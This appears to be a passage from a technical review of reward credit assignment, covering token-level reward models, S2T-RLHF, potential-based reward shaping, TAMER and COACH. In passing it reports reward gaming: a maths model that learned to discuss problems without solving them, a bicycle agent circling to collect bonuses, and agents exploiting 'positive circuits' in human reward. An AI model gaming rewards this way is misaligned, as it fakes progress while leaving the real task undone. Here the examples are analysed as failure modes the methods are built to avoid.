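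In one example, an answer listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers gave 10 where it should have given 8. The running score fell sharply at the mistake and partly recovered as the later numbers turned out right. In another, the question was the capital of Italy and the answer was "It is Rome". The score fell over "It is" and then jumped at "Rome". The words "It is" are not a mistake, but the reward model gives the bare answer "Rome" a higher score. The increments measure how each word changes the expected result, which also depends on how answers in the training data usually continue, so a true sentence can lower the score if answers that contain it tend to end badly.

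The running scores only approximate true expectations. Their errors correlated with the scores themselves, which would not happen with true expectations, so the reward model had not used all the information in the text. The scores also start too low for answers that people or models preferred and too high for rejected ones, but selection would produce this pattern even with perfect forecasts. A perfect forecast made halfway through would look too low for answers selected because they ended well. The score often jumps at the end-of-answer token, since until then a continuation could still add or correct an error. If a developer rewarded each token by the change in score, that token would receive a large reward although it has no content.

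ProcessBench is a harder test of whether dividing an overall score can locate mistakes. A model must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. The benchmark combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions into an F1 score from 0 to 100. An 8-billion-parameter TCRM model, trained only on whether final answers were right, averaged 44.9. Applying ABC's attention shares to the same model gave 24.7. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the human step labels in PRM800K scored 56.5, and the best model trained on step labels reached 78.3. Some models trained on step labels did worse than TCRM, including two 8-billion-parameter ones that scored 26.6 and 28.4. TCRM scored 23.7 when trained on general preferences instead of mathematics.

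In the reinforcement learning experiments so far, TCRM replaced PPO's value model, but its token increments were not used as rewards. Using one frozen network as both reward model and value model cut peak GPU memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. A second version added a small trained component to the network to estimate values. Gemini 3 Pro, acting as judge, preferred that version's answers in 33.7% of cases and ordinary PPO's in 34.3%. So far, the benefit is that training takes less memory and time, with answers of about the same quality. The paper leaves dense rewards to future work and suggests summing token increments over whole sentences, since single tokens may be too noisy.

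### Bargaining over the score

S2T-RLHF, a method by Chen and colleagues, divides an answer's score among its sentences, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. They chose the sentence as the main unit because, they argue, people mostly judge answers by what they claim, whether they follow instructions, and their tone, all of which take whole sentences to express.

To find out how much a sentence matters, S2T-RLHF deletes one word from it, scores the altered answer and records the drop in reward, $\Delta R$. It does this up to three times per sentence, and also records the change $\delta$ in the sentence's embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. It then looks for an influence vector $v_i$ that predicts the drops from the changes in meaning:

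$$v_i=\arg\min_{v}\sum_k\big(\Delta R_{i,k}-\langle v,\delta_{i,k}\rangle\big)^2+0.001\,\lVert v\rVert^2.$$

Three deletions provide little data for estimating a vector with many components, so the estimate depends heavily on the last term, which favours short vectors.

The sentences then "bargain" over the score. In game theory, Nash bargaining divides a gain by maximising the product of what the parties receive. S2T-RLHF borrows the idea by looking for positive numbers $b_i$ that satisfy

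$$u_i=\sum_j\langle v_i,v_j\rangle\,b_j,\qquad u_i\,b_i=1,$$

and gives sentence $i$ the reward

$$r_i=\omega_i R,\qquad \omega_i=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

A small lower limit keeps every $u_i$ positive. If the influence vectors are at right angles to each other, the rule simplifies to $u_i=\lVert v_i\rVert^2 b_i$. Since $b_i=1/u_i$, this gives $u_i=\lVert v_i\rVert$, so each sentence's share is proportional to the length of its influence vector, which measures how much the reward changes when the sentence changes. Sentences with similar influence vectors raise each other's shares. For example, if three vectors have equal length, two are identical and the third is at right angles to them, the identical two get 37% each and the third gets 26%.

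A small network then gives each token $t$ in sentence $s$ a positive number $\alpha_{s,t}$, which sets its part of the sentence's reward:

$$c_{s,t}=\frac{\alpha_{s,t}}{\sum_k\alpha_{s,k}},\qquad r_{s,t}=r_s\,c_{s,t}.$$

All the shares are positive, so every sentence in answer A gets a negative reward, including the two true ones. If the three influence vectors have lengths 1, 1 and 3, the shares are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the rewards are −0.2, −0.2 and −0.6. The false conclusion gets most of the blame, which improves on equal shares. In a good answer with one false aside, the aside gets a positive reward, and possibly the largest one, because the length of an influence vector measures how sensitive the reward is to a sentence but not whether the sentence helps.

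The version that Chen and colleagues actually trained with PPO has the same property. It multiplies the advantage of the whole answer, $A^{\text{seq}}$, by a weight for each token:

$$A_t=A^{\text{seq}}\Big[(1-\mu)+\mu\,\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\Big)\Big],\qquad w_t=\omega_s\,c_{s,t}.$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average weight, $\mu$ is between 0 and 1, and the clipping stops any token from getting an extreme weight. The bracket is never negative, so training can push the tokens of an answer by different amounts, but always in the same direction.

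Chen and colleagues trained the language model Gemma-2-9B on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with a learned reward model as the source of the scores. They compared ordinary RLHF with S2T-RLHF and two reduced versions. The sentence-only version spread each sentence's share evenly over its tokens. The token-only version gave every sentence an equal share and then divided it among the tokens. Their main measure of stability was how much PPO's objective changed from one step to the next, averaged over three runs:

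| Method | Change in objective, steps 0–1,000 | Change in objective, steps 5,000–6,000 | Drift from starting model (KL), steps 5,000–6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.0113 | 0.0111 | 0.0052 |
| Sentence-only | 0.0013 | 0.0087 | 0.0062 |
| Token-only | 0.0062 | 0.0095 | 0.0090 |
| S2T-RLHF | 0.0010 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 |

S2T-RLHF had the smallest average changes in both periods, and early in training they were less than a tenth of those in ordinary RLHF. But the reported spreads are 1.8 to 17 times these averages, so three runs can't establish the ranking. Late in training, ordinary RLHF drifted least, and its reward scores varied least in both periods.

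With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, answers from S2T-RLHF won 53% of comparisons with answers from ordinary RLHF and lost 36.5%. Their lead over answers from SCAR was smaller, at 48.1% to 43.1%. SCAR divides the score using Shapley values, which credit each part with its average effect on the total when parts are added in different orders. Scoring all the altered answers makes each training step of S2T-RLHF 81.5% slower than a step of ordinary RLHF, though SCAR is slower still.

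### Sending each criterion's score to its own tokens

Scoring an answer separately on several criteria can show that its facts are right but its conclusion is wrong, which a single overall score can't do. Two recent methods divide each criterion's score separately among the parts of the answer.

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) deals with instructions that contain many requirements, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. Rules check the exact requirements and the language model DeepSeek-V3 judges the others, always for the whole answer. A separate network, trained on labels from a language model, estimates how relevant each token is to each requirement, from 0 to 1. The method multiplies the relevance by +1 if the answer meets the requirement and by −1 if it doesn't. Within each answer, it then subtracts the mean of these values and divides by their standard deviation. Averaging over the requirements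 gives $A^{\text{tok}}_t$, and each token's final advantage is

$$A_t=A^{\text{res}}+0.5\,A^{\text{tok}}_t,$$

where $A^{\text{res}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage of the whole answer.

Subtracting the mean lets the true sentences get positive credit. Suppose each sentence of answer A is one token, and their relevance to the requirement "give the right number" is 0.1, 0.1 and 1. The token advantages are about 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. If A is compared only with the correct answer B, its GRPO advantage is −1, and the sentences end at −0.65, −0.65 and −1.71. The true sentences still get negative credit, though much less than the conclusion. If A were only slightly worse than its group, with an advantage of −0.2, the true sentences would end at +0.15.

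When trained with the token advantages, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model met every requirement on 85.2% of prompts in the IFEval benchmark and 34.7% in IFBench. The comparison model, which received the same all-or-nothing reward for whole answers but no token advantages, scored 83.0% and 33.0%. The relevance network added 8.5% to the computing time.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* finds the relevant tokens without training another network. Each automatic checker relies on some piece of information, such as the correct database query or an error message. The policy rereads its own answer twice, once with all the checkers' information in the prompt and once with one checker's information removed. If the predicted probabilities for the next token differ a lot at some position, that information matters there. The method measures the difference with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which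 runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. With $q_{k,t}$ as the distance for reward $k$ at token $t$, and $\bar q_k$ as its average over the answer, the advantage before a final rescaling is

$$A_t=\sum_k A_k\Big(0.5+0.5\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}\Big).$$

Every weight is positive here too, but the rewards can have different signs. Suppose a database query has the right format and runs without errors, but returns the wrong rows because it uses "≥" instead of ">". If the advantages for format, execution and result are +1, +1 and −1, spreading them evenly gives every token +1, including the wrong operator. If the operator has twice the average relevance to the result check and none to the other two, its weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and it gets $0.5+0.5-1.5=-0.5$. Training then discourages the mistake while still encouraging the correct format.

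The researchers tested where these distances fall. For a requirement to end with a certain phrase, about 40% of the distance fell on that phrase, which made up only 4% of the tokens. Missing content is harder to place because no token contains it. When an answer lacked required quotation marks, the distance moved to the opening token, where the first mark should have been. The relevance network in *Rubrics to Tokens* handled a similar case less well, giving low relevance to the whole of an answer that began "Answer:" when the instruction required "My Answer:".

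On database queries, this way of placing the rewards raised average accuracy from 67.3% to 68.6% with a 3-billion-parameter model and from 71.6% to 73.2% with a 7-billion-parameter one. The gains on IFBench were 2.4 and 3.2 points. On tool use, final accuracy barely changed, but a model learned the required format much sooner. After ten training steps, it produced the format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% with evenly spread rewards. Each training step took 10% to 20% longer. The method works only when someone can write down what a checker looks for, which is difficult for a general human preference.

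### Does finer division amplify noise?

Chen and colleagues argue that people express preferences about whole answers, and that dividing the resulting score too finely amplifies its noise. The extra noise comes from having to estimate each part's share. Division alone leaves the proportion of noise unchanged, because a token that gets 2% of a score also gets 2% of any error in it.

This can happen with running scores. Suppose each score has an independent error of about 0.1, and a 20-token sentence raises the true score by 0.4. The difference between any two scores then has an error of about 0.14, however far apart they are. The sentence's measured increase is therefore 0.4 give or take 0.14, while an average token's is 0.02 give or take 0.14, which is nearly all noise. The errors cancel when the increments are added up, but each token's update still contains its own error. Better running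 scores reduce the problem. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, TCRM lowered the average squared jump between neighbouring tokens from 9.18 to 0.06.

The experiments on S2T-RLHF only partly support the claim. At high learning rates, the token-only version drifted fastest from the starting model. In one run at about three times the normal rate, the rewards of both ABC and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of training, while those of S2T-RLHF held up. But S2T-RLHF also limits how much weight a token can get, so the run doesn't show that the size of the units caused the difference.

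Another comparison suggests a different cause for the token-only version's instability, which is that it gives every sentence an equal share of the score. Each token in a five-word sentence therefore gets about four times the weight of a token in a twenty-word one. When Chen and colleagues made each sentence's share proportional to its length, the early changes in the objective fell from 0.0062 to 0.0023. Both versions divide the score down to single tokens, so how finely the score is divided can't explain that difference. The difference could be chance, though, because the spreads are large.

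Finer division didn't make the answers worse at the normal learning rate either. In comparisons scored by an automatic judge, the token-only version beat ordinary RLHF by 51.4% to 38.8%, and the sentence-only version beat it by 48.5% to 39.1%. In *Rubrics to Tokens*, token-level credit appeared to stabilise training. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was rewarded only for the share of requirements it met, training became unstable and accuracy dropped sharply. Training stayed stable when the token advantages were added.

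Putting the credit in the wrong place does cause harm. When *Rubrics to Tokens* replaced the estimated relevance with random numbers, training lowered the model's accuracy on IFEval from 83.4% to 70.4%. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, shuffling the token weights within each answer removed the whole gain on database queries, but accuracy ended only half a point below that of evenly spread rewards. The damage may differ because *Rubrics to Tokens* rescales the relevance of each requirement to a fixed spread, so random numbers affect training as much as good estimates do, whereas the other method always spreads half of each reward evenly.

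## Adding local guidance without changing the best policy

Overall judgements can define success well but be too sparse to learn from. A robot that gets 1 point for opening a drawer and 0 for everything else learns nothing until it opens the drawer by chance. Local judgements can guide it towards opening the drawer, but the policy may then pursue the local rewards instead of the goal, like the mathematics model that learned to discuss problems without solving them. Potential-based shaping avoids this by adding local rewards that affect the search for a policy without changing which policy is best under the overall judgement.

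### Rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced the method in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. In lecture slides with the same title, Klassen (2016) uses a simulated bicycle to show why it is needed. Researchers had rewarded the bicycle for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. In a simplified version, every move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back therefore earns 1 point in total, so the bicycle scores more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

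The cure is to take the 3 points back whenever the bicycle retreats. In general, a developer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and adds this reward to each step:

$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor the algorithm applies to all other rewards. Ng and colleagues proved that adding $F$ leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever numbers the developer chooses for $\Phi$. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any change other than adding such an $F$ or rescaling the original reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the developer knows more about the task.

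Adding up the extra rewards along a trajectory of $T$ steps shows why the result holds:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and last is added when the policy enters a situation and subtracted when it leaves, so it cancels. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ doesn't depend on the policy. If the final potential $\Phi(s_T)$ is zero, all trajectories from the same start lose the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change.

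For answer A from the earlier example, suppose a judge of progress gives potentials of 0 at the start, 0.4 after the first sentence and 0.6 after the second. The final potential is 0, there is no discounting, and the overall verdict is −1.

| Sentence of answer A | Potential before | Potential after | Shaping reward | Overall verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "An hour has 60 minutes" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.4 |
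| "Three hours have 180" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |
| "…the answer is 200" | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | −1 | −1.6 |
| Whole answer | | | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Answer B has one sentence, and its potential is 0 both before and after it, so its shaping reward is 0 and its total is +1, still above A's −1. If a careless judge gave A's first two sentences potentials of 5 and 9, the shaping rewards would be 5, 4 and −9, which sum to 0, so A would still total −1. The totals in the last column match the running-score increments used earlier to divide A's score, because that running score ended at the verdict.

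The method also removes the zero-point problem that arose when adding sentence marks. Adding a constant to every potential except the final one lowers the totals of all answers to a question by the same amount, so it can't change which answer scores highest. Bradley-Terry scores, which are defined only up to an added constant, can therefore be used as potentials.

### Why shaping can help at all

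Klassen notes that shaping lowers the expected return of every action in a situation by the same $\Phi(s)$ under any policy, not only the best one. Nearly optimal policies therefore stay nearly optimal, and advantages don't change, so shaping would not help an algorithm that already had the exact value of every advantage.

A good potential makes it easier for an algorithm to estimate advantages from limited experience. The ideal potential is the value of the situation under the best policy. With that potential, the average shaped reward for a single step shows whether the step was a mistake, so the algorithm need not wait for the outcome. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. The potentials therefore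 serve as a first guess, which the learner corrects with experience.

Nobody knows the ideal potential in advance, since computing it would mean solving the task. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a potential that rises along an error-free proof and drops sharply at the first mistake, but treats it only as a model of good local credit because the true values are unknown.

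### What must hold for the rewards to cancel

If the final potential isn't zero, it acts as a second overall reward. Suppose the judge of progress scores answers higher when they show their working, and gives A's finished text a potential of 2.5 and B's 0.2. A now totals 1.5 and B 1.2, so the wrong answer scores higher. Without discounting, the final potential could be any constant, as long as it was the same for every finished trajectory. With discounting, a constant $c$ adds $\gamma^T c$ to the total, which depends on the trajectory's length.

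The requirement that the final potential be zero is easy to miss. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model's progress score, from 0 to 1, times a constant as the potential. They checked the theorem on a problem with three situations and a discount factor of 0.9, using four sets of potentials, one of which was 10 to 20 times as large as the ordinary rewards. The best policy stayed the same each time. But with a potential of 1 everywhere, its value fell from 0.9 to 0.71, whereas full cancellation would have lowered it by 1, to −0.1. The difference, $0.9^2=0.81$, is the final potential discounted over two steps, which remained because it wasn't set to zero. This didn't change the best policy here, but if the final situation had a potential of −3, the best policy in the same problem would be never to finish. Their progress scores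 can't be negative, although they state the theorem for any bounded potential.

The amount added on entering a situation must also equal the amount subtracted on leaving it. In the system of Hounwanou and colleagues, a language model splits the task into subgoals and scores progress towards the current one. When the agent completes a subgoal, the reward for that step adds progress on the old subgoal, perhaps 1, but the next step subtracts progress on the new one, perhaps 0. The two amounts don't cancel, so the agent keeps a bonus for each completed subgoal. In their test on 20 grid-world tasks, the average plan contained 5.3 subgoals that matched nothing in the reference solutions, so these bonuses could reward detours.

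Potentials may change during training, for instance when a developer retrains the model that predicts them. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if the algorithm uses each situation's potential from the time of the visit:

$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s',t')-\Phi(s,t),$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the agent arrived in $s$ and $s'$. They tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. In one version, each position got a new random potential between 0 and 50 at every visit. In another, the random potential ranged from 0 up to the distance from the goal, which tended to reward moving away. Across 100 runs, agents learned the 41-step route in both versions, though more slowly than without shaping.

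*Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes shaping rewards with a model that predicts how long an answer will be, is more cautious. It advises keeping the potential fixed because the standard guarantee doesn't directly apply if the potential changes along with the policy. The original theorem does assume a fixed potential, but Devlin and Kudenko's result covers the usual case in language-model training, where one version of the scorer can supply all the potentials for a finished answer. The cancellation fails only if the scorer changes between the two uses of the same potential and the code doesn't keep the old value.

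### Turning judgements of progress into potentials

People could supply potentials by comparing unfinished attempts and saying which is further along. A developer would then fit Bradley-Terry scores to the comparisons, limit the scores' range and set the final potential to zero. The recent systems work in much the same way, except that the judgements come from models.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, trained simulated robot arms to open doors, press buttons and operate kitchen appliances. The only original reward was 1 point for each step with the object in its goal position. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, compared pairs of images and chose the one closer to the goal. A smaller network $r_\psi$ learned to predict these choices, and its score set the potential:

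$$\Phi(s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s \text{ is final}\\ 0.9\,\sigma(r_\psi(s)) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The factor 0.9 keeps every potential below the reward for reaching the goal, so reaching the goal still brings a positive reward. The system recalculated the shaping rewards of all stored steps whenever the network changed.

The vision-language models judged poorly, choosing correctly in 47.7% to 75.3% of comparisons across seven tasks, where always choosing the first image would give 49.5%. On four of the tasks, the model chose whichever image came second at least 80% of the time. Shaping still sped up learning on the five tasks where accuracy was above chance, and helped slightly on the other two.

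Müller and Kudenko also tested a method that adds the learned score directly to the original reward instead of using it as a potential. It did about as well as the potential-based method at opening a window and opening a microwave, but it hindered learning a good policy on three other tasks. The comparison is close to a direct test of the theorem because both methods learned from the same kind of image judgements, though the additive method used a second model call to extract each label. They ran each method five times on each task.

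In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a program that splits a robot task into subtasks and calculates progress from the positions of the robot and objects. They used the progress score as a potential for reward shaping and added a bonus for success. On two hard tasks, lifting a peg upright and picking an object out of a hole, their system reached a success rate close to 100%, while the baseline methods stayed below 15%. The policy was also given the current subtask, so shaping doesn't account for the whole difference.

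A narrower experiment kept the subtask information and used the progress score itself as the reward at every step. Total reward kept rising during training, but the success rate rose and then fell. This is likely because a robot waiting at 90% progress receives a reward of 0.9 at every step, whereas potential-based shaping would reward it only once for reaching that point.

In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language-model agents that do household tasks and science experiments in text. For each task, they used the task description and one successful run to write an ordered list of milestones. A language model then identified the highest milestone reached in each new situation, and that milestone's position between 0 and 1 became the potential. Seven models, with no training for this purpose, picked the more advanced of two situations 92.5% of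 the time on average (guessing would give 50%) and chose the right milestone 74.7% of the time (guessing would give 15% to 20%). The correct labels came from the environments' measures of progress. On the household tasks, Zhao and colleagues removed near-ties, which makes the comparison easier.

Training with these potentials beat outcome-only GRPO in every configuration Zhao and colleagues tested, but the theorem doesn't cover their method. The shaping reward uses the discount factor $\gamma$, while the return discounts later rewards by $\gamma\rho$ per step, where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, answer A's shaping rewards would contribute $0.4+0.1-0.15=0.35$ to the return of its first sentence, even if the final potential were 0. Zhao and colleagues use $\rho$ so that the return depends on when progress happens. They also keep the final potential, which gives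 a failed run credit for partial progress.

Other systems for language models use the theorem's form without its full guarantee. *TACO* (2026) tests whether a model can answer correctly early in its reasoning and again after using a tool, then rewards the difference. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from statistics over groups of runs and turns the one-step differences in potential into advantages.

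GRPO makes the guarantee hard to keep. If GRPO adds an answer's rewards into one score, correct shaping adds the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt. Subtracting the group average removes that constant, so shaping has no effect. If GRPO instead normalises each step's reward, it subtracts an average at every step, and those subtractions don't cancel when answers have different numbers of steps. *TACO* therefore presents the theorem as an argument that the form of its reward is sound, without claiming that the whole training procedure preserves the best policy.

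### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem is about which policy is best, but training may never find that policy. In Müller and Kudenko's experiments, many runs with only the original reward never reached the goal and scored zero throughout, although the best policies were the same as with shaping. Devlin and Kudenko found a similar problem in a game where two agents earn 10 points by coordinating, lose 10 by failing to, and can settle for a safe 5. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate less than 10% of the time. Random potentials made them coordinate more often by changing what they tried, even though the potentials carried no useful information.

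For the same reason, a bad potential can slow training a lot. A judge who looks only at tidiness would assign a lower potential when the robot moves a chair to reach a stain. The robot can still learn that moving the chair leads to more reward, but only after trying it despite the immediate penalty. Müller and Kudenko studied wrong judgements by replacing the vision-language model with a program whose labels had a chosen error rate. On the door-opening task, runs with mostly wrong labels tended to start out worse than runs without shaping. Over the whole training run, every shaped version did better than the original reward alone, even with all labels wrong. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the extra rewards made the robot explore more, so the experiment doesn't show that bad judgements are harmless on tasks where exploration is easier.

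Step marks stay in the total, so they are not potentials, and filtering or gating them by the outcome doesn't by itself make them cancel. A developer can make them cancel by using their running total as the potential and setting it to zero at the end. Answer A's first two sentences then receive +1 each and its last receives −2. If A also included the idle sentence about seconds, the last would receive −3, so padding would gain nothing. However, a correct answer with two true sentences before its conclusion also gets −2 at the end, and training may discourage good conclusions until the value model learns to predict that deduction.

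Giving up the guarantee is sometimes worthwhile. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write ordinary bonus rewards for grid-world tasks, such as a bonus for picking up a key. The model's first bonuses lowered success from 64.4% to 38.2% on a task with lava to avoid, and from 99.8% to 85.3% on a small key-and-door task, though results varied widely between runs. On a larger key-and-door task, success was 2.3% with the original reward alone and 97.6% with bonuses that the model had revised after short training runs. Wang and colleagues could measure success directly, which let them catch bonuses that lowered it.

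Potential-based shaping also preserves every mistake in the overall judgement. The systems above mostly relied on a simulator to judge success, and simulators rarely get it wrong. A learned reward model can err far more often, as the overall preference model of Wu and colleagues did, and shaping would preserve whichever policy that model ranks highest. Suppose a rater misses the error in answer A and gives the whole answer +1. A and B then tie, and the −1 on A's last sentence can't break the tie, because the conversion from marks to potentials discards the last mark.

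## Leaving the long view to the human and optimising each step alone

Potential-based shaping optimises for the overall judgement and uses local judgements only to speed up learning. Other methods rely on the local judgements, on the assumption that a person who judges a step has already considered where it leads. For example, a driving instructor who says "good" when a learner checks the mirror is thinking of the upcoming lane change. If each judgement already includes the consequences of the step, adding up the judgements counts those consequences again.

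Suppose a trainer wants a robot to reach a door, which is worth 1 point, and marks each step by the result it leads to. Every step on a route to the door gets a mark of 1, so a five-step route totals 5 and a ten-step route totals 10. An algorithm that maximises the total chooses the longer route, although the trainer made no mistake. An algorithm that maximises only the current mark gains nothing from the detour.

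### TAMER

The best-known method of this kind is TAMER, which dates from 2008. A person watches an agent act and presses one key for reward and another for punishment. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe its three parts. Because people react with a delay, TAMER first spreads each key press over the agent's last few actions. It then trains a model $\hat R_H(s,a)$ to predict the feedback a person would give to action $a$ in situation $s$. Finally, it picks the action with the highest prediction:

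$$a=\arg\max_{a'}\hat R_H(s,a').$$

Optimising each step alone is reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0. The algorithm doesn't have to estimate future rewards, so learning a policy becomes an ordinary prediction problem. The drawback is that the person has to teach the whole route to the goal, because the model learns which actions the person approves of but not what the goal is.

Knox and Stone noticed that several other projects using human feedback had also discounted future reward heavily, with discount factors of 0.7 or 0.75. Developers who program a reward themselves rarely go below 0.9. Knox and Stone's explanation starts with how people give feedback. Of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more reward than punishment and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more reward than punishment even though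 their agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

### Positive circuits

Generous feedback causes trouble when an algorithm adds it up. Suppose a goal is five steps away, and the trainer gives +1 for each step towards it and −0.5 for each step back. The task ends at the goal, and the discount factor is 0.99. Walking straight there earns

$$1+0.99+0.99^2+0.99^3+0.99^4\approx 4.9,$$

while stepping forward and back forever earns

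$$\frac{1-0.5\times 0.99}{1-0.99^2}\approx 25.4.$$

The best policy is to walk to the last square before the goal and then go back and forth, which earns about 27.6. To make the agent finish, the trainer could give about 25 points for the last step, or take away a full point for each step back. With a discount factor of 0, the agent only compares +1 with −0.5 in each square, so it walks to the goal.

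*Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) calls this the positive circuits problem. It is the same fault that made the bicycle ride in circles, except that here the rewards come from a person teaching naturally.

In a later article, Knox and Stone tested how often this happens. In one experiment, they took reward models from 19 people who had used TAMER on the hill-climbing car and trained new agents on them with different discount factors. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 did. The agents that did worst at the task generally collected the most predicted approval. However, these people had trained agents that optimised only for immediate feedback, and they might have given a far-sighted agent different feedback.

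A second experiment removed that doubt. Forty-two online workers trained an agent in a 30-square maze, each with one of five discount factors. Success fell as the discount factor rose, and the difference between discount factors of 0 and 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006). After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit. Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* gives a lower figure of 66.7%, but on either count most trainers created one. Even among trainers who punished more than they rewarded, half created a positive circuit.

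The problem can also be fixed without ignoring the future. Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with one change. When the agent reached the goal, it returned to the start and could keep earning approval. With this change, repeatedly walking to the goal in the five-step example earns +1 at every step, or 100 in total, which is more than any circuit earns. In the maze, agents did about equally well at every discount factor below 1.

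Far-sighted agents also learned more about the task. Of the 19 agents that workers trained successfully at a discount factor of 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten squares off the best route. When an obstacle blocked that route, nine of the 19 found another way. Only one of 14 agents did so at a discount factor of 0.9, and none did at lower values.

This success depended on an algorithm that could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per step. Large tasks have too many situations for that, so algorithms concentrate on those near the agent. When Knox and Stone tried this approach in the maze, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. They suspect that squares the trainer had already praised looked better to the agent than squares it had never visited. They therefore recommend ignoring future feedback in current applications and leaving far-sighted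 learning from human feedback to research.

### Feedback that depends on the learner

TAMER assumes that a person's feedback on an action stays much the same as the agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested that assumption. Online workers trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing green squares. For two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the worker's group. In the third round, every dog took the same passable route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest.

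On a scale from −50 to 50, workers gave the first step of that route an average of 9.8 if the dog had been behaving badly before it, −18.3 if its behaviour had been passable and −10.8 if it had been good. On average, they rewarded the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and penalised it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that human feedback resembles an advantage, which compares an action with what the policy usually does. Suppose a dog can take three routes, worth 0, 5 and 8 points. If the dog always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of +5. Once the dog always takes the best route, the middle one has an advantage of −3. An action the dog always takes has an advantage of 0, so praise should fade as the dog learns.

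The experiment is better evidence for the change of sign than for the exact formula. The passable dog did what it had done before, so its step had an advantage of about 0, yet it received the harshest marks. Workers may have been punishing a lack of progress. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) notes from earlier TAMER studies that feedback becomes rarer as training goes on, but this could also be because people get tired of pressing keys.

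If feedback is an advantage, an algorithm can use it directly. MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the person's mark $f_t$ where other policy optimisation methods put an estimated advantage:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha f_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. COACH needs no value model, and silence leaves the policy as it is. A version for robots also passes some of each mark back to earlier actions.

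One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined skills. Praise could even make it unlearn an action. The trainer had taught the robot to stay still near a ball with a quick burst of rewards, and to drive forward when a cylinder was in view. With both objects in view, the robot stayed still and the trainer rewarded it once, but it then drove forward. TAMER had learned to predict a large reward for staying still, so a single small reward lowered that estimate below its estimate for driving forward. In COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely. The comparison is only an illustration, since it involved one expert trainer who knew how both algorithms worked.

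### What a mark means

The right algorithm depends on what people mean by their marks. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, compared three possible meanings: a reward for the step's immediate result, an advantage, or a statement of whether the trainer would have done the same (1 for yes, 0 for no). They tested TAMER, Q-learning and E-COACH. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action. E-COACH, their own variant of COACH, discounts later marks and credits each one to all the earlier actions in the same attempt.

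| Meaning of a mark | TAMER | Q-learning | E-COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | Fails, because it ignores later rewards | Proven to work | Proven to converge |
| Agreement with the trainer's policy | Works if it explores enough | Works, with the limit below | Proven to converge, with the limit below |
| Advantage | Unclear in theory, struggled in the test | Worked in the test, no proof | Proven to converge |

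The convergence proofs for E-COACH show that it reaches a policy that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best policy. E-COACH can handle feedback given as either rewards or advantages. Future advantages average out to zero, so adding them up makes the updates noisier but doesn't bias them. The original COACH has no discount factor, so it can give distant rewards too much weight when the feedback consists of immediate rewards.

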